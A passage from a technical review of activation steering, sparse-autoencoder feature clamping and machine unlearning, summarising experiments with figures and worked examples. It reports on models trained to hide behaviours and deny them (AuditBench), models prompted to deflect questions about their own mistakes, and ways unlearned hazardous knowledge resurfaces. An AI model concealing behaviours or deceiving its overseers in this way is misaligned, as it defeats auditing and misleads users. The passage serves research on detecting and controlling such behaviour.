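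Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives more detail on the same experiments. Overall, steering moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the type of training prompt. The share was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six behaviours that responded best, and around half for the six that responded worst.

The paper and the thesis used Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13, as Tan and colleagues had. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable on that 2023 model, but it is little evidence about newer ones. The tests were also all multiple-choice, and a model may choose one letter but behave differently when it writes a full answer. Still, Luo and colleagues' sycophancy vector also backfired on some questions in Qwen3-14B, which suggests that newer models can have the same problem.

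### Steering under a changed prompt

A deployed model receives system prompts (standing instructions from whoever runs the application) and user messages that the developer never tested. Tan and colleagues made vectors with an ordinary system prompt, then tested them after adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered. For the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", for example, they told the model either that humans were watching it or that they weren't.

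Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt tended to stay easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This pattern is a concern for safety because developers most need steering to work when a prompt has moved the model away from its usual behaviour.

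### Why one vector does not fit every input

Contrastive activation addition applies the same shift to every input. Suppose the difference between the wanted and unwanted activations is (2, 0) for seven out of ten questions and (−2, 0) for the other three. The average is (0.8, 0), so steering pushes all ten inputs to the right, the wrong way for three of them. Collecting more questions of the same kind will make the estimate of the average more accurate, but steering will still push 30% of inputs the wrong way.

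Braun and colleagues found that the average cosine between the steering vector and each training pair's difference predicts this problem. In the example, the cosine is 1 for seven pairs and −1 for three, so the average is 0.4. Behaviours with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

The thesis also compares the lengths of the differences with the length of their average, the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the vector shorter. In the example, each difference has length 2 and the vector has length 0.8, a ratio of 2.5. When all the differences are equally long, the average cosine is exactly 1 divided by this ratio. The ratio was near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest, which correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for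 the easiest behaviours, the differences were therefore far from sharing one direction.

The separation between the two sets of activations along the steering vector also helped predict how well steering worked. Activations for wanted and unwanted answers formed distinct clusters for behaviours that responded well, but the clusters overlapped for behaviours that responded badly. With that overlap, no single shift could move most of one cluster across without pushing some inputs too far.

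Both measurements take little compute and need no steering experiments, so a developer can use them to reject a poor vector early. They can't confirm that a vector is good, because they predict which behaviours will respond better on average, not which of a user's questions steering will fail on.

### Other steering methods and the comparison with prompting

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of these, the function vector, replaces worked examples in a prompt. For translation into French, a researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads example translations, then adds the result to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. If the method works, the model should translate about as well as it does with examples.

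Function vectors were compared with prompts containing five examples. With the original settings, they reached 90% of the prompts' accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised this to 52%. Task vectors, which replace the activations at one layer with activations recorded from a prompt with examples, reached that level in 35% of combinations. These figures use the best layer for each combination, so they favour both methods.

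The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of late and early layers. It raised accuracy on one TruthfulQA measure from 26% to 32% in Llama 7B, but lowered it from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. These results don't directly test contrastive vectors, but they do show that success on one or two models is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Da Silva and colleagues found nothing in the models' architecture that explained which ones would respond.

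An obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model to behave differently. Da Silva and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which steering with SAE features did worse than simple prompting. Supporters of steering dispute how far this result generalises, and attribute much of the gap to poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. Either way, a developer should compare steering with a well-written instruction, because trying one takes very little effort.

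Another problem with SAE features is that each one needs its own steering strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights could predict that strength. For each feature, they looked for the smallest multiplier that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tested features in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

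Features with many similar directions in the SAE's dictionary usually needed less steering strength. In the clearest case, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between the density of a feature's neighbourhood and the required strength was −0.546. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, which may help produce the same behaviour. If the cosine between two features is 0.4, adding 5 units of one also adds about 2 units along the other.

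The correlation helps a researcher decide which features to try first, but it can't replace the search, because the SAE's weights barely predicted the value needed. In Qwen3-8B they predicted only whether a feature would respond at all. If the explanation is right, the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least specific. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and at layer 20 they discarded about 24% of outputs as degenerate, for example because the model repeated one token many times. That is reasonable for comparing features, but a test of control should count those outputs as failures.

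### Steering only when needed

Steering every token is unnecessary if most are already fine. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the usual fixed shift with two methods that leave such tokens alone. They first fitted a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest responses. They then scored each token by its projection onto the probe's direction and used the probe's boundary to decide whether to steer it.

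Suppose honest responses average 7 on this score, dishonest ones average 2, and the boundary is 4.5. Three tokens score 2, 4 and 6. In their simplest settings, the methods would do the following:

- The fixed shift adds 5 to every token, giving 7, 9 and 11.
- The target method moves every token below the boundary to 7, giving 7, 7 and 6.
- The mirror method reflects every token below the boundary across it, giving 7, 5 and 6.

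Herbster and colleagues tested all three on full written answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion test, the system prompt told the model to be dismissive towards people in distress. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

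| Condition | Honesty | Coherence in honesty test | Compassion | Coherence in compassion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed shift | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

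All three methods recovered most of the lost compassion and more than half of the lost honesty, with little loss of coherence. On the judge's scale, though, an honesty score between 60 and 75 means only partial disclosure of the mistake. The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength from the same sweep that produced the scores. Because the scores are averages, they don't show how many answers became less honest.

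The results depended heavily on where the edit was applied. Llama's honesty score was 75 when the fixed shift applied to both the prompt and the words the model generated, but 38 when it applied only to the generated words. The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so a developer has to search for the best layers again for each new model.

The newer methods also needed much stronger steering than the simple example suggests. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. That standard deviation was calculated from averages over whole responses, and single tokens vary more, but the edit may still produce activations that the model would never reach on its own.

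### Side effects

Steering can produce the target behaviour but make the model worse at other tasks. Herbster and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which the unsteered Llama scored 82.2%.

| Method | MMLU accuracy with honesty steering | MMLU accuracy with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target method | 65.8% | 78.3% |
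| Mirror method | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The target method did the most damage under honesty steering, even though it is meant to leave harmless text alone. In Llama, the activations on ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method treated them as lies and moved them a long way. The mirror method moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it did less damage to tokens just below the boundary. But it was the least effective at restoring honesty in both Llama and Qwen.

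The fixed shift had another drawback, which a test of single replies would have missed. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the fixed shift made Llama repeat itself more and more, and its replies became less coherent. Llama repeated itself least with the mirror method.

Steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, according to research that Herbster and colleagues cite. A developer who steers a model to be more compassionate should therefore rerun its safety tests, including those unrelated to compassion.

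### The case for using steering anyway

Steering requires little data and no retraining. Herbster and colleagues used only 50 training scenarios for each trait, although they had to search for a layer and a strength. The edit had no measurable effect on speed. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it.

An operator can also turn steering up or down or remove it, which is much harder to do with a change made by training. Steering can also work when the problem is in the prompt. A good system prompt gave Llama a higher honesty score than steering did, but it can't help if someone has replaced it with a malicious one.

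The same honesty vector worked in situations quite unlike its training examples. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method. In a version of the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the impostors being more honest rather than playing worse. The mirror result is better evidence for that explanation, because the target method had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points and may have made the impostors worse at the game.

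In another experiment, fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions as well. Steering the fine-tuned model with a vector taken from the original model, using the target method, raised its honesty on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. But on a broader test, 24.2% of the steered model's answers were still misaligned, compared with 40.7% before steering and none for the original model. A developer who measured only honesty might have concluded that steering had repaired the model.

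These benefits are substantial. A measure that prevents half of a model's bad answers can be worth having alongside filters and safety training. The results support the claim that steering reduces certain kinds of misbehaviour, but showing that it keeps behaviour within stated limits would require much lower failure rates than any measured in these experiments.

### Finding a hidden behaviour is easier than preventing it

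The most impressive result comes from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. Its models have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator questions each model to try to work out what it is hiding. Without steering, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases. When Herbster and colleagues let it steer the model towards honesty using the target or mirror method, it succeeded in 83% to 91%.

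The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool had reached 35% to 39%, slightly worse than no steering. Herbster and colleagues changed both the training examples and the steering method, so it is unclear which change made the difference. But the comparison shows that a poor result for one honesty vector is not evidence against all of them.

This success is much stronger evidence that steering can help diagnose a model than that it can control one, because an investigator can ask many times and needs only one useful answer. Suppose a steered model admits to its hidden behaviour in 20% of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one confession in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if a developer relied on the same steering to make the model honest with users, it would fail in 80% of conversations.

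Mistakes also do less harm in an investigation. If steering makes a model output a false confession, the investigator can check it by testing the model without steering, whereas a user who receives a false answer may have no way to check it. A confession doesn't stop the behaviour, however, so a model whose output describes inserting flaws into code may keep inserting them with steering on or off.

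### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a developer tests a steered model on 1,000 inputs and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be about 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

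A limit of 0.3% allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. A 0.3% limit may be good enough for a steered model whose failures are clumsy replies, but probably not for one whose failures could help someone cause serious harm.

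The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword search that found only 57.5% of them. If a developer's judge missed failures at the same rate and found none in 1,000 inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.52%.

Prompts made from the same template may not be independent. A developer might produce 1,000 prompts by writing 50 templates and filling in 20 names for each. If the model responds the same way to every version of a template, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the limit is 5.8%.

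The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it is an average over all of them. If 1% of the inputs come from a customer with an unusual system prompt, the test will include about ten of them, and no failures in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for that customer. The experiments with changed prompts are a reason to sample such groups separately and in larger numbers.

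Hostile users are harder to test for, because they don't choose their inputs at random. Even if they did, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts against a model with a 0.3% failure rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt would probably need far fewer attempts.

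## Testing whether an ablated or unlearned concept is gone

Developers sometimes want a model to fail at a whole class of questions, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon. An edit can achieve this by removing the information from the model or by only keeping it out of the answers. The model answers wrongly in both cases, so telling them apart takes further tests.

### Clamping features

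In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small chat models from Google's Gemma family fail biology questions by changing SAE features. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For the older model, that left 172 of 1,273.

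To choose features, they ran the SAE on text about dangerous biology and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features active on more than a small share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%. They ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology text and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

Farrell and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero, the usual ablation, had almost no effect. One feature that was active on text about evolution and natural selection was also strongly active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model gave the correct answer, A, with probability above 0.99, and still did with the feature at zero. The probability of A began to fall when they set the feature to about −10. Near −20, the model gave answer C with probability above 0.99.

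This edit is called clamping. If an active feature has strength z and direction d, clamping it to −c gives

x′ = x − (z + c)d.

Clamping a feature to −c removes zd, which is ordinary ablation, and a further cd, which is steering applied only when the feature is active. In the toy model, the sentence at (4, 3) had 3 units of the address feature. Clamping that feature to −5 moves the sentence to (−0.8, −3.4) and lowers its address score from 4.8 to −3.2, well below the average of 2 for sentences without an address. SAE features are never negative on their own, so clamping one to a negative value puts the model in a state that no input would produce. The model may then fail because the edit disrupts it, even if the knowledge is intact.

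To check for this, Farrell and colleagues pushed the activations along random SAE directions whenever the biology features were active. In the newer Gemma model, this caused much less unlearning and did more damage to ordinary text, so the choice of direction mattered. Random directions worked just as well in the older model, where the biology features may have only detected the topic and any large push may have been enough to cause the unlearning.

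Clamping lowered the biology score about as much as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) did. RMU is a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text and holds them steady on other text. Clamping hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but hurt prediction of ordinary web text less.

### More selective edits

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects. They discarded features that were active on harmless biology text and clamped the others only when their activation exceeded a small threshold. A second version used the biology features only as a trigger. When any of them passed the threshold, the edit set a single other feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

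| Edit to Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology accuracy | Accuracy on selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp the biology features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamp the refusal feature | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Clamping the refusal feature brought biology accuracy close to chance and lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects by 3.6 points. Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and retention into one score, and this edit scored 0.82 to RMU's 0.81. The RMU models had used Wikipedia as the example of text to preserve, while the clamps had used harmless biology, which probably gave the clamps a slight advantage on subjects close to biology.

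The refusal feature has no obvious connection with biology, so its success is more evidence that these edits detect a topic and then disrupt the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues searched for prompts that would elicit the correct answers, both the RMU model and the clamped one wrote gibberish, whereas a model that merely lacked the knowledge should still write sentences. The researchers also point out that stronger attacks have broken established unlearning methods, so the failure of their own attack is weak evidence of robustness.

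Selecting features is harder when the target is one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace this to the way SAEs learn. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one for each concept. The reconstruction error is then

Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ),

where Eⱼ is the average squared size of concept j's part, and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. In one Qwen model, the main directions of background text carried about 329 times as much energy as the main directions left in the target text after removal of that background. With sizes of 329 and 1, capturing one more per cent of the background reduces the error by 3.29, while capturing everything about the person reduces it by only 1. Training therefore favours features that mix the person with much else.

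The SCALPEL method adds a contrastive term to the SAE's training that rewards features for staying similar across rewordings of the same person's facts and differing from those on other text. Selectivity is a feature's average activation on the target divided by its average on the background. The five most selective features per person averaged 1.9 for an ordinary SAE, 4.0 for a simple contrastive one and 24.5 for SCALPEL. A feature that scores 1.9 is more than half as active on the background as on the target, so subtracting it harms both.

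Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that a model can know about only from fine-tuning. In three small models, SCALPEL preserved much more of the model's other abilities than an ordinary SAE did at the same level of forgetting. It was competitive with RMU and with gradient difference, another fine-tuning method.

### The model under the edit

The three papers agree that all of these SAE methods edit the model only at run time, so anyone who runs the weights without the clamp has the original model. A clamp can support a claim of control over a model that people reach only through its operator's servers, but results on the clamped model can't show that anything has been removed from the weights.

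SAE features can also guide changes to a model's weights. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which generates text by repeatedly filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They trained small additions to the weights that shrank the activations along 64 selected SAE directions at each of three layers. For comparison, they did the same with random directions.

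| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random from the SAE | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected from the SAE | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Random directions account for about two-thirds of the drop in cybersecurity accuracy. The selected directions lowered accuracy further but also reduced general knowledge more. At a weaker setting, cybersecurity accuracy over three training runs was almost the same with selected directions (41.2%) as with random ones (41.1%).

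Seo and Kim then asked the strongly edited models to write out answers to 100 of the cybersecurity questions. The model with selected directions suppressed left 91% blank, and the one with random directions suppressed left 90%. The multiple-choice score did not show this because it is based on comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which always yields an answer even if the model can no longer write.

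### Testing the outputs

Blank answers are easy to detect, but a model that writes fluently and gives a wrong answer may still give the right one on another attempt. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, scored several fine-tuning methods on TOFU by whether the model's answer implied the correct one. RMU lowered the score from 26.7 to 17.4. But the RMU model's leakage score over 64 sampled answers was 96.7, worse than the original model's 84.3. The best method on this measure still scored 73.7.

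A model may also give the information away when a question approaches it indirectly. For example, it might fail to name France as the country of Louis Joseph's citizenship but still name the continent. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions with six logical forms and tested six unlearning methods on three models. They measured forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning).

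In Llama-3.1-8B, an unlearning method called task vectors reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and by 63.5% on questions that follow a chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another method, attention shifting, increased accuracy by 54.8% on questions that apply a general rule to a case.

Some of these differences may come from the questions. There are far fewer continents than countries to guess from, and a question that lets the reader eliminate alternatives may narrow the choice further. Qian and colleagues used language models to write and check the questions, and they acknowledge that this could introduce shortcuts. Testing a model that never learned the facts would show how many questions can be answered correctly without them.

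They also tried to recover correct answers without teaching the models anything. They tested Llama after gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Among direct questions whose answers seemed forgotten, sampling recovered 42.4%, changing the prompt recovered 51.9%, and storing the weights at lower precision recovered 85.7%. The last result suggests that unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding undid most of the change. Developers often round weights to make models cheaper to run, so they could restore unlearned answers by accident.

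PALU, the most resistant method on Llama, kept all these recovery rates below 13%, but it also halved the model's score on a broad reasoning test. Like the blank answers, Qian and colleagues' recovery rates are hard to interpret without a measure of how well the model still works.

### Testing the representations

A model's output can be insensitive to information that its last hidden state contains. The final layer computes every token's logit from the hidden state R:

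V = WR + b.

If moving R along some direction v adds the same amount to every logit, anything stored along v has no effect on the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, with two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and logits of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let S be the sensitive information, and let μ be the average position of R along v for each value of S. If ε measures how unequally a step along v changes the logits, the output carries at most ε²·Var(μ) information about S. The hidden state carries a minimum amount that depends on the spread of μ relative to the noise along v. Because that minimum doesn't depend on W or b, training can bring the leakage at the output to zero by changing only the last layer, without lowering the minimum. The theorem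 assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the prompt and of S. It shows that such suppression is possible, but not that unlearning methods cause it.

To look for suppression in real models, they trained a separate probe at each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own output layer. Each probe learned to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states on 80% of the questions and was tested on the other 20%. On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the hidden states than from the output. On a set of news articles, the unlearned models' outputs reproduced little of the text, but the probes recovered a significant amount at many layers.

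After three different unlearning methods, models gave the wrong year for the stag party Paul O'Grady hosted for Elton John and David Furnish. They answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 recovered the correct year, 2005, each time. RMU had passed an earlier test with linear probes on multiple-choice questions, yet these probes recovered much of the information it was meant to remove. Earlier experiments on erasure had likewise found that one kind of probe can detect a concept that another misses.

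A probe trained on most of the unlearned material may learn some of it, or learn which answers are typical. To measure this, a tester can fit the same probe to a model that was never trained on the material. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the unlearned model retains some of the material.

### Testing after further training

The last test is to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on a small part of the forgotten news articles. They then measured how much text the model reproduced word for word and how well it answered questions about the whole set. Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 on word-for-word reproduction and 63.7 on the questions.

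| Unlearning method | Verbatim text, before → after further training | Knowledge, before → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS, their own method, trains the model to make such probes fail. It had the lowest scores on both measures after the further training. But two methods ended with verbatim scores well above 56.3, the score before unlearning. The further training must have taught those models text they had not memorised before, so part of the other gains may also be new learning.

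Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough to separate the two. Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all true". The first layer's weights show directly which clauses the network has encoded. Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one clause, then retrained them for up to 60 epochs (passes over the data). They counted the clause as recovered if the network recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

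| Unlearning method | Distance from the original encoding | Median epochs, forgotten clause only | Median epochs, all clauses | Median epochs, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never recovered | never recovered |

The distance is 0 if the weights for the clause point the same way as before and 1 if they point in an unrelated direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the encoding almost unchanged, and the clause often came back when the networks trained only on other clauses. This is strong evidence that the weights still held the clause, since the new data contained no examples of it. The weights also moved back almost exactly along the line they had followed during unlearning.

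Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first on data without the forgotten clause. The second network's weights did not resemble the old encoding, but it still learned the clause in 17 epochs when trained only on that clause. Fast relearning from direct examples therefore does not prove that a network had kept the knowledge. The difference between 7 epochs and 17 is more informative than either number.

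A network that answered "yes" to every input would recognise 100% of those that satisfy the clause, so the recovery measure is weaker evidence than the comparison of weights. Nobody can read the weights of a large language model this way, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to such models.

### Copying features from the original model

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for retained information by restoring the missing features. They used a vision transformer, a network that classifies images, pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection. They fine-tuned it on two sets of ten classes, then made it forget one class from each: birds from CIFAR-10 and gas pumps from ImageNette. They compared 12 methods, including a control in which they fine-tuned the pretrained network again without the forgotten class.

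They used SAEs to find 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to gas pumps. Ablating these features in the original model lowered accuracy on the forgotten class by between 83 and 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. They then ran each image of the forgotten class through both the original and the unlearned model and replaced each selected feature in the unlearned model with

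z_unlearned + 10(z_original − z_unlearned).

The later layers of the unlearned model computed the answer from the result. Jang and colleagues repeated this at layers 8, 9 and 10. The highest accuracy on the forgotten class at any of these layers was as follows.

| Method | Birds: after unlearning → highest after restoration | Gas pumps: after unlearning → highest after restoration |
|---|---|---|
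| Retrain (control) | 0.0% → 99.6% | 0.0% → 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% → 94.0% | 0.0% → 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% → 96.3% | 0.0% → 100.0% |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0% → 99.4% | 0.0% → 96.9% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% → 86.7% | 0.0% → 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% → 48.3% | 0.0% → 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% → 27.2% | 0.7% → 0.2% |
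| Bad-T | 9.5% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Eight of the 12 methods rose above 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods only suppress the class and leave its features intact in the middle layers. They also conclude that EU-K, which resets layers, achieves deletion, their term for removing the class's representation.

The formula doesn't support either conclusion. Suppose a bird feature has a strength of 3 in the original model. If the unlearned model has lost the feature, its value is 0, and the procedure sets it to 30. All of that signal comes from the original model. If the feature has weakened to 2.5, the procedure sets it to 7.5. If it is still at 3, the procedure changes nothing. A large recovery therefore requires the unlearned model's features to differ from the original's, but it may occur whether they have weakened slightly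 or disappeared. A large recovery does show that the later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird".

A recovery of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose a method resets only the layers after layer 8. Layer 8 then computes exactly what it did in the original model, and a probe there would detect birds as easily as before. The procedure would have no difference to amplify, so accuracy would stay at zero. EU-K's result shows that copied features no longer lead to the answer "bird", but they may still be present. Some low scores may also come from the restoration disrupting the model. With Bad-T, accuracy on birds fell from 9.5% to below 1%.

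The strongest reason for caution comes from the control network, which was fine-tuned without any CIFAR-10 birds. Restoration still raised its accuracy on birds from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many birds. But someone who asks for images to be deleted should get something close to this control, a network fine-tuned again without those images. If such a network scores the same as one in which a class was merely hidden, the test can't identify a successful deletion.

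A fairer test would copy the original values without amplifying them. Repeating the procedure on a network pretrained on data without birds would also help. If "bird" came back there too, the copied signal would probably be the cause. Jang and colleagues note other limits. They tested only image classifiers and whole classes, an SAE's features depend on its training settings, and SAEs can extract features even from networks with random weights.

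### A signal behind a threshold

In some networks, changing a single number restores a hidden signal without copying any activations. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis. They then trained the networks to stop outputting B while keeping the compressed representation fixed.

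The output for B is max(0, s + b), where s is a weighted sum of the representation and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose s is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −1, both sums are negative and the output is always zero. With a bias of 0, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.1, so they again differ depending on whether B is present.

Across 100 networks, putting back the old bias partly restored detection of B, raising the AUROC from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

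Samanta and colleagues also tried a change that only looked like recovery. They replaced max(0, s + b) with the absolute value of s + b. In the example, with the bias at −1, the output rises to 0.5 when B is present and to 0.9 when it is absent. In the experiment, the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. A recovery test therefore also needs inputs without the concept. The restored accuracies for the vision transformer were measured only on images of the forgotten class, so they don't include this check.

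The hidden signal became much weaker when training could also change the representation. Training the other outputs shrank B's contribution, because B interfered with them without helping to predict them. Restoring the old bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe scored 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. Its score fell to 0.502 when Samanta and colleagues added a little noise to the representation, so the remaining signal was faint enough for small disturbances to hide.

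Restoring the bias requires a copy of its old value, so outsiders without that copy couldn't use this method as an attack. Samanta and colleagues also note that the networks are small, that B is a known input and that their theory holds only under certain conditions. They don't claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

### Suppression or representational removal

In 30 of the same networks, the AUROC for B was 0.853 before any edit. Suppressing the output lowered it to 0.504, and erasing the concept from the representation with LEACE lowered it to 0.502, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two edits apart. But restoring the original bias after suppression raised the AUROC to 0.820. LEACE had left the bias unchanged, and the output layer could still get almost no information about B from the edited representation. Because A shares an axis with B,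 LEACE also more than doubled the reconstruction error for A, which suppression did not change.

If a probe can still find the concept in the edited model's own activations on fresh inputs, the edit has only suppressed it. Whether a concept counts as removed from a model's representations depends on the layer and the kind of predictor used to test for it. For example, the network with the faint trace of B passes the test with linear probes but fails it with decision trees. Features copied from another model can't show whether the concept remains, because they bring it in from outside.

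A probe may also recover an answer that was already in the input. For example, it may find "bird" in a network's activations for a picture of a bird even if the network has learned nothing about birds. This shows that the concept is present in the representation, but not that the weights hold any knowledge of birds. The question about the stag party, however, doesn't contain the year 2005. If a probe recovers that year from an unlearned model but not from a model that never saw the article, the year must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

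## Testing whether training data have been deleted

Suppose a model is a single number, the mean of its training data. The data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, so the model stores 10. The person who supplied the 30 asks the owner to delete it, and the owner responds by blocking any answer about 30. The stored number is still 10, so someone who knows the other four values can recover the fifth:

5 × 10 − (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) = 30

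If the owner instead retrains the model on the remaining four values, the new model stores 5. Anyone who knows those values could have calculated 5 without the model, so nobody can learn anything about the 30 from it.

The owner can also reach 5 without retraining. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, give a formula for removing m values from a stored mean of n values:

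new mean = n/(n − m) × (old mean − sum of deleted values/n)

In the example this is 5/4 × (10 − 30/5) = 5. The calculation counts as deletion because it gives the same result as retraining.

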